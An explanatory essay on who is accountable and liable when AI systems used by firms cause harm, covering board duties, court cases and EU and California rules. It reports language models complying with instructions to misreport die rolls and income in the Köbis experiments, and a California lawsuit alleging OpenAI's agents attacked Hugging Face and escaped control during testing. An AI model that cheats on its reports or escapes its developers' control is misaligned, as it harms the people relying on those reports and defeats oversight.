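Some economic statistics are too indirect to be much use in measuring human influence over the economy. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* points to the velocity of money, roughly the number of times a dollar is spent in a year, which fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. The fall is consistent with income shifting from workers to owners, who spend a smaller share of it. But central banks also created a great deal of money after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, which would lower the velocity of money without any change in who has influence.

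None of the measures in the table directly tests whether people can still change the outcome. Researchers could check whether a company adopts another strategy when shareholders reject an AI system's, and how much the change costs. They could also measure how long a ministry takes to apply different benefit rules after voters elect a party that promised them. Once a year, the ministry could have its staff calculate a sample of benefits without AI. If they could no longer do it, the minister could hardly use the right to switch the system off.

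## Who is accountable inside the firm

A bank uses an AI system to assess small-business loans. After an update, the system begins to treat any fall in sales as a sign of trouble, including the drop many shops have every January. It recommends refusing a $40,000 loan to a grocer who wants to replace her cold room, and a human reviewer confirms the refusal. The grocer could easily have repaid it. Over two months, the bank turns away several hundred sound businesses for the same reason.

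Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In this invented case, it depends on what each person knew and could have changed.

| Person | What they knew | What they could change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The grocer's accounts and the AI's one-line reason | This refusal, in the three minutes allowed | Missing anything obvious in that time |
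| Manager | Reviewers handled 160 cases a day, and overrides had fallen from 6 to 2 percent | The quota and the rules for overrides | A quota that left no time for careful checks |
| Chief risk officer | Nobody had tested the update on seasonal businesses | Whether and when to install it | Installing it untested |
| Board | The cost of processing a loan had fallen | What management must report, and who runs the bank | Never asking how often the system was wrong |

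Junior staff knew the most about the grocer, but senior managers had the most control over the system. The reviewer had the grocer's accounts but could not have delayed the update. The chief risk officer had that power but had never heard of the grocer. If blame requires both detailed knowledge and control, it is hard to find anyone who had enough of both.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a version of this problem in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper about machines that learn. We usually blame people for an outcome only if they understood what was happening and could have prevented it. A programmer who writes every rule can, in principle, predict what a machine will do. But if the machine changes its behaviour as it learns, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unfair,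 and that society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

One reply is that people can be to blame for an error without having foreseen that particular error. The chief risk officer couldn't have predicted that the grocer would be refused, but she knew that updates sometimes introduce errors and that a test on last January's applications would have taken a few days, so she is to blame for skipping it. Similarly, a restaurant owner who switches off the fridge overnight is to blame for the food poisoning even without knowing which customer will fall ill. This reply works whenever somebody skipped a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't cover an error that no reasonable test would have found.

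Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated systems usually act under people who supervise them and can change or stop them, and that these people are mainly responsible. This is convincing for the chief risk officer but less so for the reviewer, whose authority over each loan is mostly formal.

The problem is also older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many officials contribute to a decision that none seems responsible for it. The usual answer is to hold the organisation responsible as well. The bank can apologise, reconsider the loans and repair the system even if none of its employees did anything seriously wrong.

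Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci pointed out in 2021 that blame is only one kind of responsibility. Others include the duty to explain what happened and to prevent it from happening again. A truly unpredictable error may leave nobody to blame, but the bank can still appoint someone to find the cause, explain it to the grocer and fix it. Given these replies, the gap is much smaller than Matthias suggested, and firms can close most of what remains by assigning these duties in advance.

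### The moral crumple zone

When a firm hasn't assigned responsibility, people may blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The case also shows that operators don't always deserve sympathy, since investigators found the driver had been looking at her phone.

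The bank's reviewer is in a similar position because her name is on the refusal. If 1 percent of the AI's recommendations are wrong and she reviews 160 cases a day, she sees an average of 1.6 errors a day. Even if she catches 80 percent of them, she misses one about every three days, or roughly 70 in a working year. A bank that disciplined reviewers whenever one of these errors came to light would punish its most careful staff too. It would be fairer to compare how many planted errors each reviewer catches under the same workload.

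When the AI is usually right, reviewers already have little reason to pay attention, and excusing them completely would take away one of the reasons they have. The bank can hold the reviewer accountable for what she could have noticed in three minutes, and the manager for giving her so little time.

### How delegation affects honesty

Nobody at the bank wanted to refuse sound loans, but delegation can also help people get a result they want and would be embarrassed to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

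In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report for them.

| Method | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
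| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more the less precisely they had to say what they wanted. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

For the 15 percent figure, Köbis and colleagues counted any setting other than full accuracy as cheating, so a participant who moved the dial by one notch counted as dishonest, though she may not have thought of it as lying. But the main results also held when the researchers measured how much the reports exceeded the true rolls.

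In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask AI agents to cheat significantly more than human ones. In a later game about declaring income for tax, the difference was significant but small. On average, people intended AI agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents 85.0 percent.

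The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions told them to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time across the two games, even though they earned more by obeying. Four language models complied about 60 to 95 percent of the time. Reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair changed the behaviour of GPT-4, the oldest, but the other three still cheated on the die rolls most of the time. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most.

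These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. The experiments with rules, training data and goals should stay relevant longer, because they tested how people give instructions and didn't use language models. But the largest possible bonus in those experiments was only 60 cents, so they are weak evidence of how an executive would behave with her career at stake.

Delegation sometimes makes people behave worse, but it can also make them more cooperative when a group faces a shared risk, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to delegate to other people tended to pick those who would give away the least. People therefore use human intermediaries as well as AI to avoid feeling selfish.

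The goal dial resembles how executives often instruct AI systems. If the chief risk officer tells the lending system to maximise profit, it might learn to steer struggling borrowers towards loans with high late fees. She could truthfully say that she never asked for this. A human loan officer might have refused or complained. The bank could remove much of this excuse by requiring anyone who sets a goal for an AI system to list unacceptable ways of reaching it.

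### Executives who are unsure who decides

It is hard to hold an executive accountable for an AI system if her colleagues don't agree that she is responsible for it. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer that asked whether it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI. Only 34 percent of top executives said yes, compared with 53 percent of board members and 57 percent of senior managers below the top level.

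The survey had only 116 respondents. If 30 of them were top executives, the margin of error on the 34 percent would be about 17 points either way, so the ranking of the three groups is uncertain. But even in the most confident group, more than 40 percent did not say that accountability was consistently clear. At the bank, the chief risk officer and the head of technology might each assume that the other had tested the update.

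Executives can also lose their jobs over AI, but this may not make them more careful. In another survey that Gerut mentions, 80 percent of American chief executives thought their job was at risk if their AI projects failed. That gives them a good reason to finish projects on time, which is harder if they delay an update to test it.

### What directors owe the company

The board seldom sees individual loans. Its legal duties depend on where the company is incorporated, which for many large American companies is Delaware.

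Under the business judgement rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, with reasonable information and in the company's interest, and don't ask whether it was the best decision. A project with a 70 percent chance of earning $30 million and a 30 percent chance of losing $20 million is worth $15 million on average, but directors would reject it if they had to pay for any loss themselves and received little of the gain. Judges also find it hard to assess a decision fairly once they know it turned out badly.

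Under Delaware company law, directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence, which means something close to recklessness. A company's charter can also excuse them from paying damages for such a breach. Shareholders therefore usually have to show bad faith, which no charter can excuse.

**Reliance on others** also protects directors. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law covers directors who rely in good faith on company records, on information from officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The law firm Goodwin, in *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), doubts that raw AI output fits any of these categories. Directors can question a human adviser, whose professional reputation is at stake, and a company's own controls make its records reliable, but an AI tool offers neither assurance. Goodwin advises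 directors to test AI output and treat it as one input among several.

The legal position is probably different if a person presents the AI's analysis. If the chief risk officer tells the board that she has checked the system's loan forecasts, the directors are relying on her. If a director asks a chatbot the night before the meeting and votes on its answer, no one else has vouched for that answer. This distinction is sensible, but it gives boards a reason to have an officer vouch for AI output whether or not she has checked it. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera, a professor of company law, stresses that the law protects only informed reliance, so a board that never reconsiders whether a system works may lose the protection.

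**The duty of oversight**, under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, makes directors liable if they act in bad faith by setting up no system for reporting serious problems, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Matera adds that, since a more recent case involving McDonald's, executives have a similar duty within their own areas and must pass credible warnings upwards.

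Matera argues that AI leaves this standard unchanged but makes good faith harder to demonstrate. If a monitoring system misses a problem, the directors can't have consciously ignored a warning that never appeared. But they may receive signs that the monitoring is failing. His example, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is a system that raises fewer and fewer alerts while complaints or regulators' enquiries suggest that problems are not declining. If complaints from refused borrowers rose while the bank's overrides fell from 6 to 2 percent, a careful board would ask whether the reviewers had stopped checking.

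### The Boeing ruling

*Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes a judge who once called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show what determines whether such a claim succeeds.

The first case, involving Boeing, followed two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let the case proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a safety committee and to tighten its reporting to the board.

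The second began after January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work afterwards. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing and had set production targets the company could not meet safely.

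In August 2026, Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* before trial. Any claim belonged to Boeing itself, so the shareholders could pursue it only if too few directors could decide impartially whether the company should sue. The shareholders argued that most directors could not be impartial because they would probably be liable themselves. Zurn disagreed because the complaint alleged no facts pointing to bad faith.

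The complaint had 95 pages of alleged warnings, nearly all from routine reports to the board. Zurn gave three reasons why these were not enough. Many concerned business risks, such as inexperienced workers, rather than breaches of the law. Some gave the directors too little detail to show that they needed to act. Others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. She also worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, which would encourage boards to ask for less of it.

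The ruling is hardest to accept where it deals with workers who wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step. Management told the board that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that its efforts had not yet meaningfully improved the situation. Zurn treated this as a continuing risk that management was trying to reduce rather than a warning that required the board to step in.

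On that reasoning, a bank's directors would probably not be liable even if they heard for two years that reviewers missed half of all planted errors, as long as managers kept retraining the reviewers. Shareholders would also have little chance of winning a lawsuit over the grocer's loan. The board heard nothing about error rates, but refusing sound borrowers is bad business rather than a crime, and losing a few hundred loans would hardly threaten the bank. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the directors had learned that the system was illegally discriminating between borrowers and had done nothing.

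In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) recommend that boards keep records of how they investigate and follow up problems. Their law firm represented Boeing and the directors, so they stress what protects a board in court. The same records would help a company find out what went wrong, but only if somebody acts on them.

### Showing that a person made the judgement

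European scholars have questioned whether courts should defer so readily to a board's decision when AI has shaped it. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out that courts defer on the assumption that directors are the main authors of their decisions. There may be no human judgement to defer to if directors accept the output of a system they don't understand and never question.

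The European Union's AI Act requires firms that use certain high-risk systems, including some that assess people's creditworthiness, to arrange human oversight and keep records. The Act doesn't directly regulate boards, but Montagnani and Passador expect these requirements to lead people to demand more of directors too. In their view, directors deserve deference only if they can show how they supervised the AI and used their own judgement. In practice, directors would need to document why they relied on a system, though Montagnani and Passador don't propose a new legal duty.

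This reverses the position in the Boeing case, where the shareholders had to produce facts suggesting bad faith before the directors had to justify anything. It would also expose a board that had never discussed the AI used in its lending.

Montagnani and Passador warn that paperwork could replace the judgement it is supposed to record. An AI system can write a page of standard reasons, and a director can sign it in a minute. The record would be more convincing if it set out what the directors asked, what tests they saw and which recommendations they rejected.

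### Naming a responsible person in advance

Britain prevents some disputes over who was responsible by assigning responsibility in advance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. Regulators can fine her or ban her from such work if the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas and they can show that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

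The regime covers software failures. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure the bank had enough assurance that its IT supplier was ready. An executive who installs an AI vendor's update without checking the vendor's assurances is in much the same position.

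"Reasonable steps" is a far stricter standard than the absence of bad faith. If the lender were British and its untested update broke a regulator's rule, the chief risk officer could lose her own money and career, while the directors of a Delaware company would probably be safe in similar circumstances. But naming her as the responsible person helps only if she has the power to stop the update. If the chief executive can overrule her, or she has no budget for testing, she becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

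The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted in June 2026 on guidance for financial firms worldwide. The draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contains 12 practices, including clear responsibilities throughout the organisation and human oversight matched to the risk of each use. The FSB strongly encouraged boards to consult the practices but did not intend them as an international standard, and firms can choose those that suit their size and the importance of their AI. The guidance therefore can't replace a law like Britain's, though a national regulator could use it to judge which steps were reasonable.

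The draft accepted that people can't review every decision an AI agent makes. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft favoured having people set an agent's limits and expected other AI systems to do more of the monitoring, while institutions and individuals remained ultimately accountable. Accountability then has to rest with whoever sets the limits and decides that the monitoring is good enough, rather than with reviewers, because people no longer see most decisions.

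The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. Firms should define in advance when an agent needs human approval, and higher-risk uses need closer oversight, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Another good reason to drop it is that a bank can question, discipline or dismiss an employee, but doing so to an AI agent holds nobody to account.

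The FSB warns that an agent's behaviour can change when it gains new tools or instructions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Approval at launch is therefore not enough. The bank also needs to know who approved each later change. In its reply to the consultation, JPMorgan Chase suggested giving each agent its own identifier and, in some uses, recording who invoked, approved, configured or supervised it. With these records, an investigator could trace the grocer's refusal past the reviewer who signed it to the officer who approved the January update.

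## Who is liable to customers and others outside the firm

To get compensation, or even an explanation, for the refused loan, the grocer needs a legal right against the bank or the firm that supplied its AI system. The bank could dismiss its chief risk officer without paying the grocer anything, and its directors owe their duties to the company, not to her.

### Why the law makes firms pay

Suppose a travel company's chatbot gives 1,000 customers a year the wrong advice about refunds, costing each of them $600. The company could pay staff $100,000 a year to test the chatbot's answers, which would prevent half the mistakes and save customers $300,000. If customers bear the losses, testing only costs the company money. If the company has to compensate them, testing leaves it $200,000 better off. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI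 liability, uses this reasoning to explain why immunity makes firms less careful.

Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The $100,000 test easily meets this standard. A company that runs the test would owe nothing for the other 500 mistakes. Under strict liability, it would pay for those too, however careful it had been.

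The company would test the chatbot under either rule, but the choice of rule can affect whether it uses a chatbot at all. Suppose the chatbot saves $350,000 a year in wages, and the staff it replaced made no mistakes. Under negligence, the company gains $250,000 after paying for the tests. Under strict liability, it would also owe customers $300,000, so it would lose $50,000 and go back to using staff.

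Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, a principle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed. Suppose 200,000 people a year use the chatbot, and each could avoid its mistakes by spending ten minutes reading the refund policy. At $20 an hour, their time would cost about $667,000, more than the mistakes themselves cost. The company can prevent half of the mistakes for $100,000, so it makes sense for the company to bear the losses.

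### Where liability fails

Some people never find out that a firm harmed them. If only one in ten of the travel company's customers traces the loss to the chatbot and claims, testing costs the company $100,000 but saves it only $30,000 in compensation. A court could restore the incentive to test by awarding each customer who claims ten times their loss, but courts rarely do this for honest mistakes. In hiring, experts also think there have been few lawsuits over AI tools partly because many applicants don't know that employers use them, according to a Reuters report translated on Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

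Other losses are easy to trace but too small to justify a lawsuit. If a billing system overcharges a million people by $5 each, the firm gains $5 million and no customer has a reason to hire a lawyer. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, or a suit by a regulator or attorney general on behalf of the public can solve this.

A firm may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up with $100,000 in assets sells an AI agent that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so a $20,000 precaution that removed the risk would be worth taking. But the start-up can't lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it only $1,000 on average. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless firms more. The law can also make a richer firm in the supply chain liable for the same harm.

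### Fault and the autonomous AI defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, argue that others were at fault, and raise any other defence.

The law probably changes little for now. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that anyone had tried it in California. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case, although the trade group TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability for any harm associated with AI.

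Liability is harder to settle when an AI system does something nobody expected. The Assembly analysis quotes another committee's view that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. Business groups objected that the bill might also keep out relevant evidence, and the legislature later added the clause that protects evidence about foreseeability. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the AI, not the company, caused the harm, but it can argue that no careful company would have foreseen this kind of harm. That argument should often fail too, because in negligence law, as in ordinary blame, usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

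Removing a defence doesn't help someone who has no claim. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that a lender had no duty under negligence law to take care when handling a borrower's request for new mortgage terms. American courts are generally reluctant to award damages when negligence causes financial loss but no injury or property damage. The grocer would face that obstacle whether a person or an AI system had made the mistake.

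A government can sometimes sue under other laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

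California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is far too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. Court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which the state also requests, would matter much more.

### What a chatbot promises

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had suggested that he could apply for its reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada did not allow this and refused to refund the difference. Rivers (2024) decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

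Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. It also suggested, in Rivers's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. According to Dentons, a law firm, Rivers found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

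The ruling makes economic sense, since Air Canada could correct its chatbot far more easily than every passenger could check it. Sookman (2024), in a commentary on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling a small step beyond earlier cases about automated tools that followed fixed instructions. Other courts don't have to follow a small claims tribunal, but many probably would because the reasoning is simple. However, Moffatt had to pursue the claim for more than a year to recover the price of a cheap flight, and most people would have given up.

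### Contracts that AI agents make

The grocer is usually bound by the deal when her agent buys a fridge from another agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which forty-nine American states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or read the terms. The official comments to the Act treat such an agent as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. If the fridge matches its description but is too noisy for the grocer, she will probably have to keep it unless the seller accepts returns.

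The Act gives people some protection when they deal with a machine. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 can cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake, she reports it promptly and she hasn't benefited from the goods. The rule doesn't clearly cover errors by her agent, which are likely to become more common than her own.

Ordinary contract law can sometimes undo a deal that one side made by mistake, particularly if the other side knew of the mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how this applies to trades made by software. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. The majority examined what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the program only followed his instructions.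 He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood.

This approach is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own bargaining strategy. Suppose the seller's agent notices that the grocer's agent has confused dollars with cents, and quickly accepts its offer. No person knows about the mistake, but the seller still profits from it. In 2024, a United Nations commission adopted a model law on automated contracting that suggests a better rule. One side could not rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. The rule is optional, and countries would have to put it into their own law.

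### Hiring software and the firm that sells it

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used software from Workday, which sells personnel and payroll systems. Every application failed. He alleges that Workday's AI screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., so probably nobody read the application.

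In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software and that anti-discrimination law applies to employers. Federal judge Rita Lin allowed most of the case to continue. American anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and she held that a software company can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent when an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out older workers, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

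Lin used a hypothetical to explain the gap this closes. A vendor secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. At this stage she had to assume that his allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't show that Workday discriminated.

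In June 2026, Lin allowed applicants in other states to pursue claims under California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools in California, as Duane Morris's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In November, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

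Workday says that it made none of the decisions and that each employer chooses which features to switch on. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence, because most job applications end that way. Rejection rates for similar applicants in the two groups would be much more informative. If Lin refuses to let applicants sue together, most probably won't sue at all, since few could afford to prove on their own how the software handled their applications.

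### Explaining a refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, an American lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and state the main reasons. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. For a business with revenue of up to $1 million, the lender can instead tell the owner that she has a right to ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in 2022 that a lender can't avoid this duty by using a model too complicated to explain. A later administration can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the Act.

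This right could help the grocer more than a negligence claim. If the bank writes that her sales fell sharply in January, she can send accounts showing that they fall every January and recover by March. Several hundred letters giving the same reason might also help a journalist or regulator find the faulty update. But the bank doesn't have to reconsider. The stated reason also has to be the real one, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its result. A careful lender would therefore check that changing the stated factor changes the recommendation.

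### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can explain her side, contest the result and demand that a human reconsider it. The GDPR protects people but not companies, so it would cover a European grocer who borrows in her own name.

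The word "solely" lets a lender avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the score indicates. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

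In the SCHUFA and Workday cases, the courts both focused on who had real authority rather than formal authority. Both were also concerned about the practical consequences. If only the bank's final step counted, the woman could demand an explanation only from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice added that a firm must explain in understandable terms how it used someone's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for firms to use automated decisions for contracts, even where a person could have made the decision instead.

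### Europe's product and AI rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from a defective product, including a defect that a later update introduces. If technical complexity makes a case extremely hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

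However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data that people use only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. A family could claim if a faulty AI controller set fire to their kitchen, but someone who lost a job or a loan because of a bad score could not. Most economic decisions that now involve AI therefore fall outside Europe's strictest liability rule.

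The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of this gap. If a victim proved that a firm had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims must still rely on each country's ordinary fault rules, which differ in what victims must prove.

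The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover hiring software as well as credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act will also give people a right to an explanation of some decisions. It relies mainly on fines, which go to the state, not the person harmed.

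### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

Suppose one vendor supplies the faulty lending system to 500 banks. The vendor could test the update on seasonal businesses for $50,000. If each bank ran its own test for $5,000, the total would be $2.5 million. The vendor should therefore be liable for faults that affect every customer. But only the bank decides how long its reviewers spend on each loan and sees its own borrowers' complaints, so it should be liable for failures in its reviews and in how it handles complaints.

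In theory, the law's initial choice of who is liable might not matter much, because banks made to pay could offer the vendor more money for a tested update or insist that it cover their losses. In practice, vendors often use standard contracts that cap their liability at a year's fees. Under such a contract, a bank that pays the vendor $200,000 a year and loses $2 million because of the update would recover at most a tenth of its loss. A small bank can't easily negotiate better terms or inspect the model, so the vendor has little reason to prevent the fault, even though it could do so most cheaply.

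California's AB 316 applies to the whole supply chain. Baker Botts's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that a deployer can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, even if it knew little about how the model worked. Courts can still divide responsibility among the companies involved, according to Littler's *California's 2026 AI Legislation Wave* (2026). Baker Botts advises companies to review who covers AI claims under their contracts and to keep records of tests and updates.

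For financial losses, California generally lets a victim collect the full amount from any defendant who shares the blame. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the vendor 70 percent at fault and the deployer 30 percent. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the deployer pays the full $100,000. The rule protects the victim when a vendor can't pay, and gives deployers a reason to choose vendors that can. It is harsh on a small deployer, but the victim had no say in the deployer's choice of vendor.

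The EU's product directive places more of the burden on the developer. A deployer normally becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it sells the system under its own name or changes it substantially without the original manufacturer's control. It is unclear how much a deployer can adjust a language model before the change counts as substantial. Changing a greeting shouldn't count, but retraining the model on the deployer's own data might well.

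### Whether a required reviewer protects anyone

Many of these rules assume that a human reviewer makes automated decisions safer. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. Evidence from firms raises similar doubts, because reviewers often have little time and little to gain from finding a mistake.

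A weak reviewer can leave people worse off. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people. If a hurried employee checks every refusal and catches 20 percent of the mistakes, 20 people get their loans. But the lender may then claim that its decisions are not solely automated, so the other 80 have no right to demand a proper review. Without the employee, all 100 could demand one. If half did, and a careful reviewer corrected 80 percent of those cases, 40 people would get their loans. The hurried check gets more people their loans only if fewer than a quarter would otherwise have asked for a review, which is quite possible when people don't know that software refused them.

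Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person nominally reviewed it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and applied the rules on automated decisions. But the drivers had to go to court to establish this, and the records of what the staff did belonged to Uber.

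California's new "No Robo Bosses Act" is more specific about what a reviewer must do. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must evaluate the case independently, corroborate the system's conclusion and disregard any recommendation they can't verify, as Littler explains. The Act was due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026). If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for missing three shifts, the reviewer would have to check the attendance records and might find that he was on approved leave. The worker's lawyer can later ask to see what the reviewer checked, which is much better evidence of an independent review than a signature.

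None of these rules sets a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. Liability for wrong decisions would give firms a reason to improve review without such a detailed standard.

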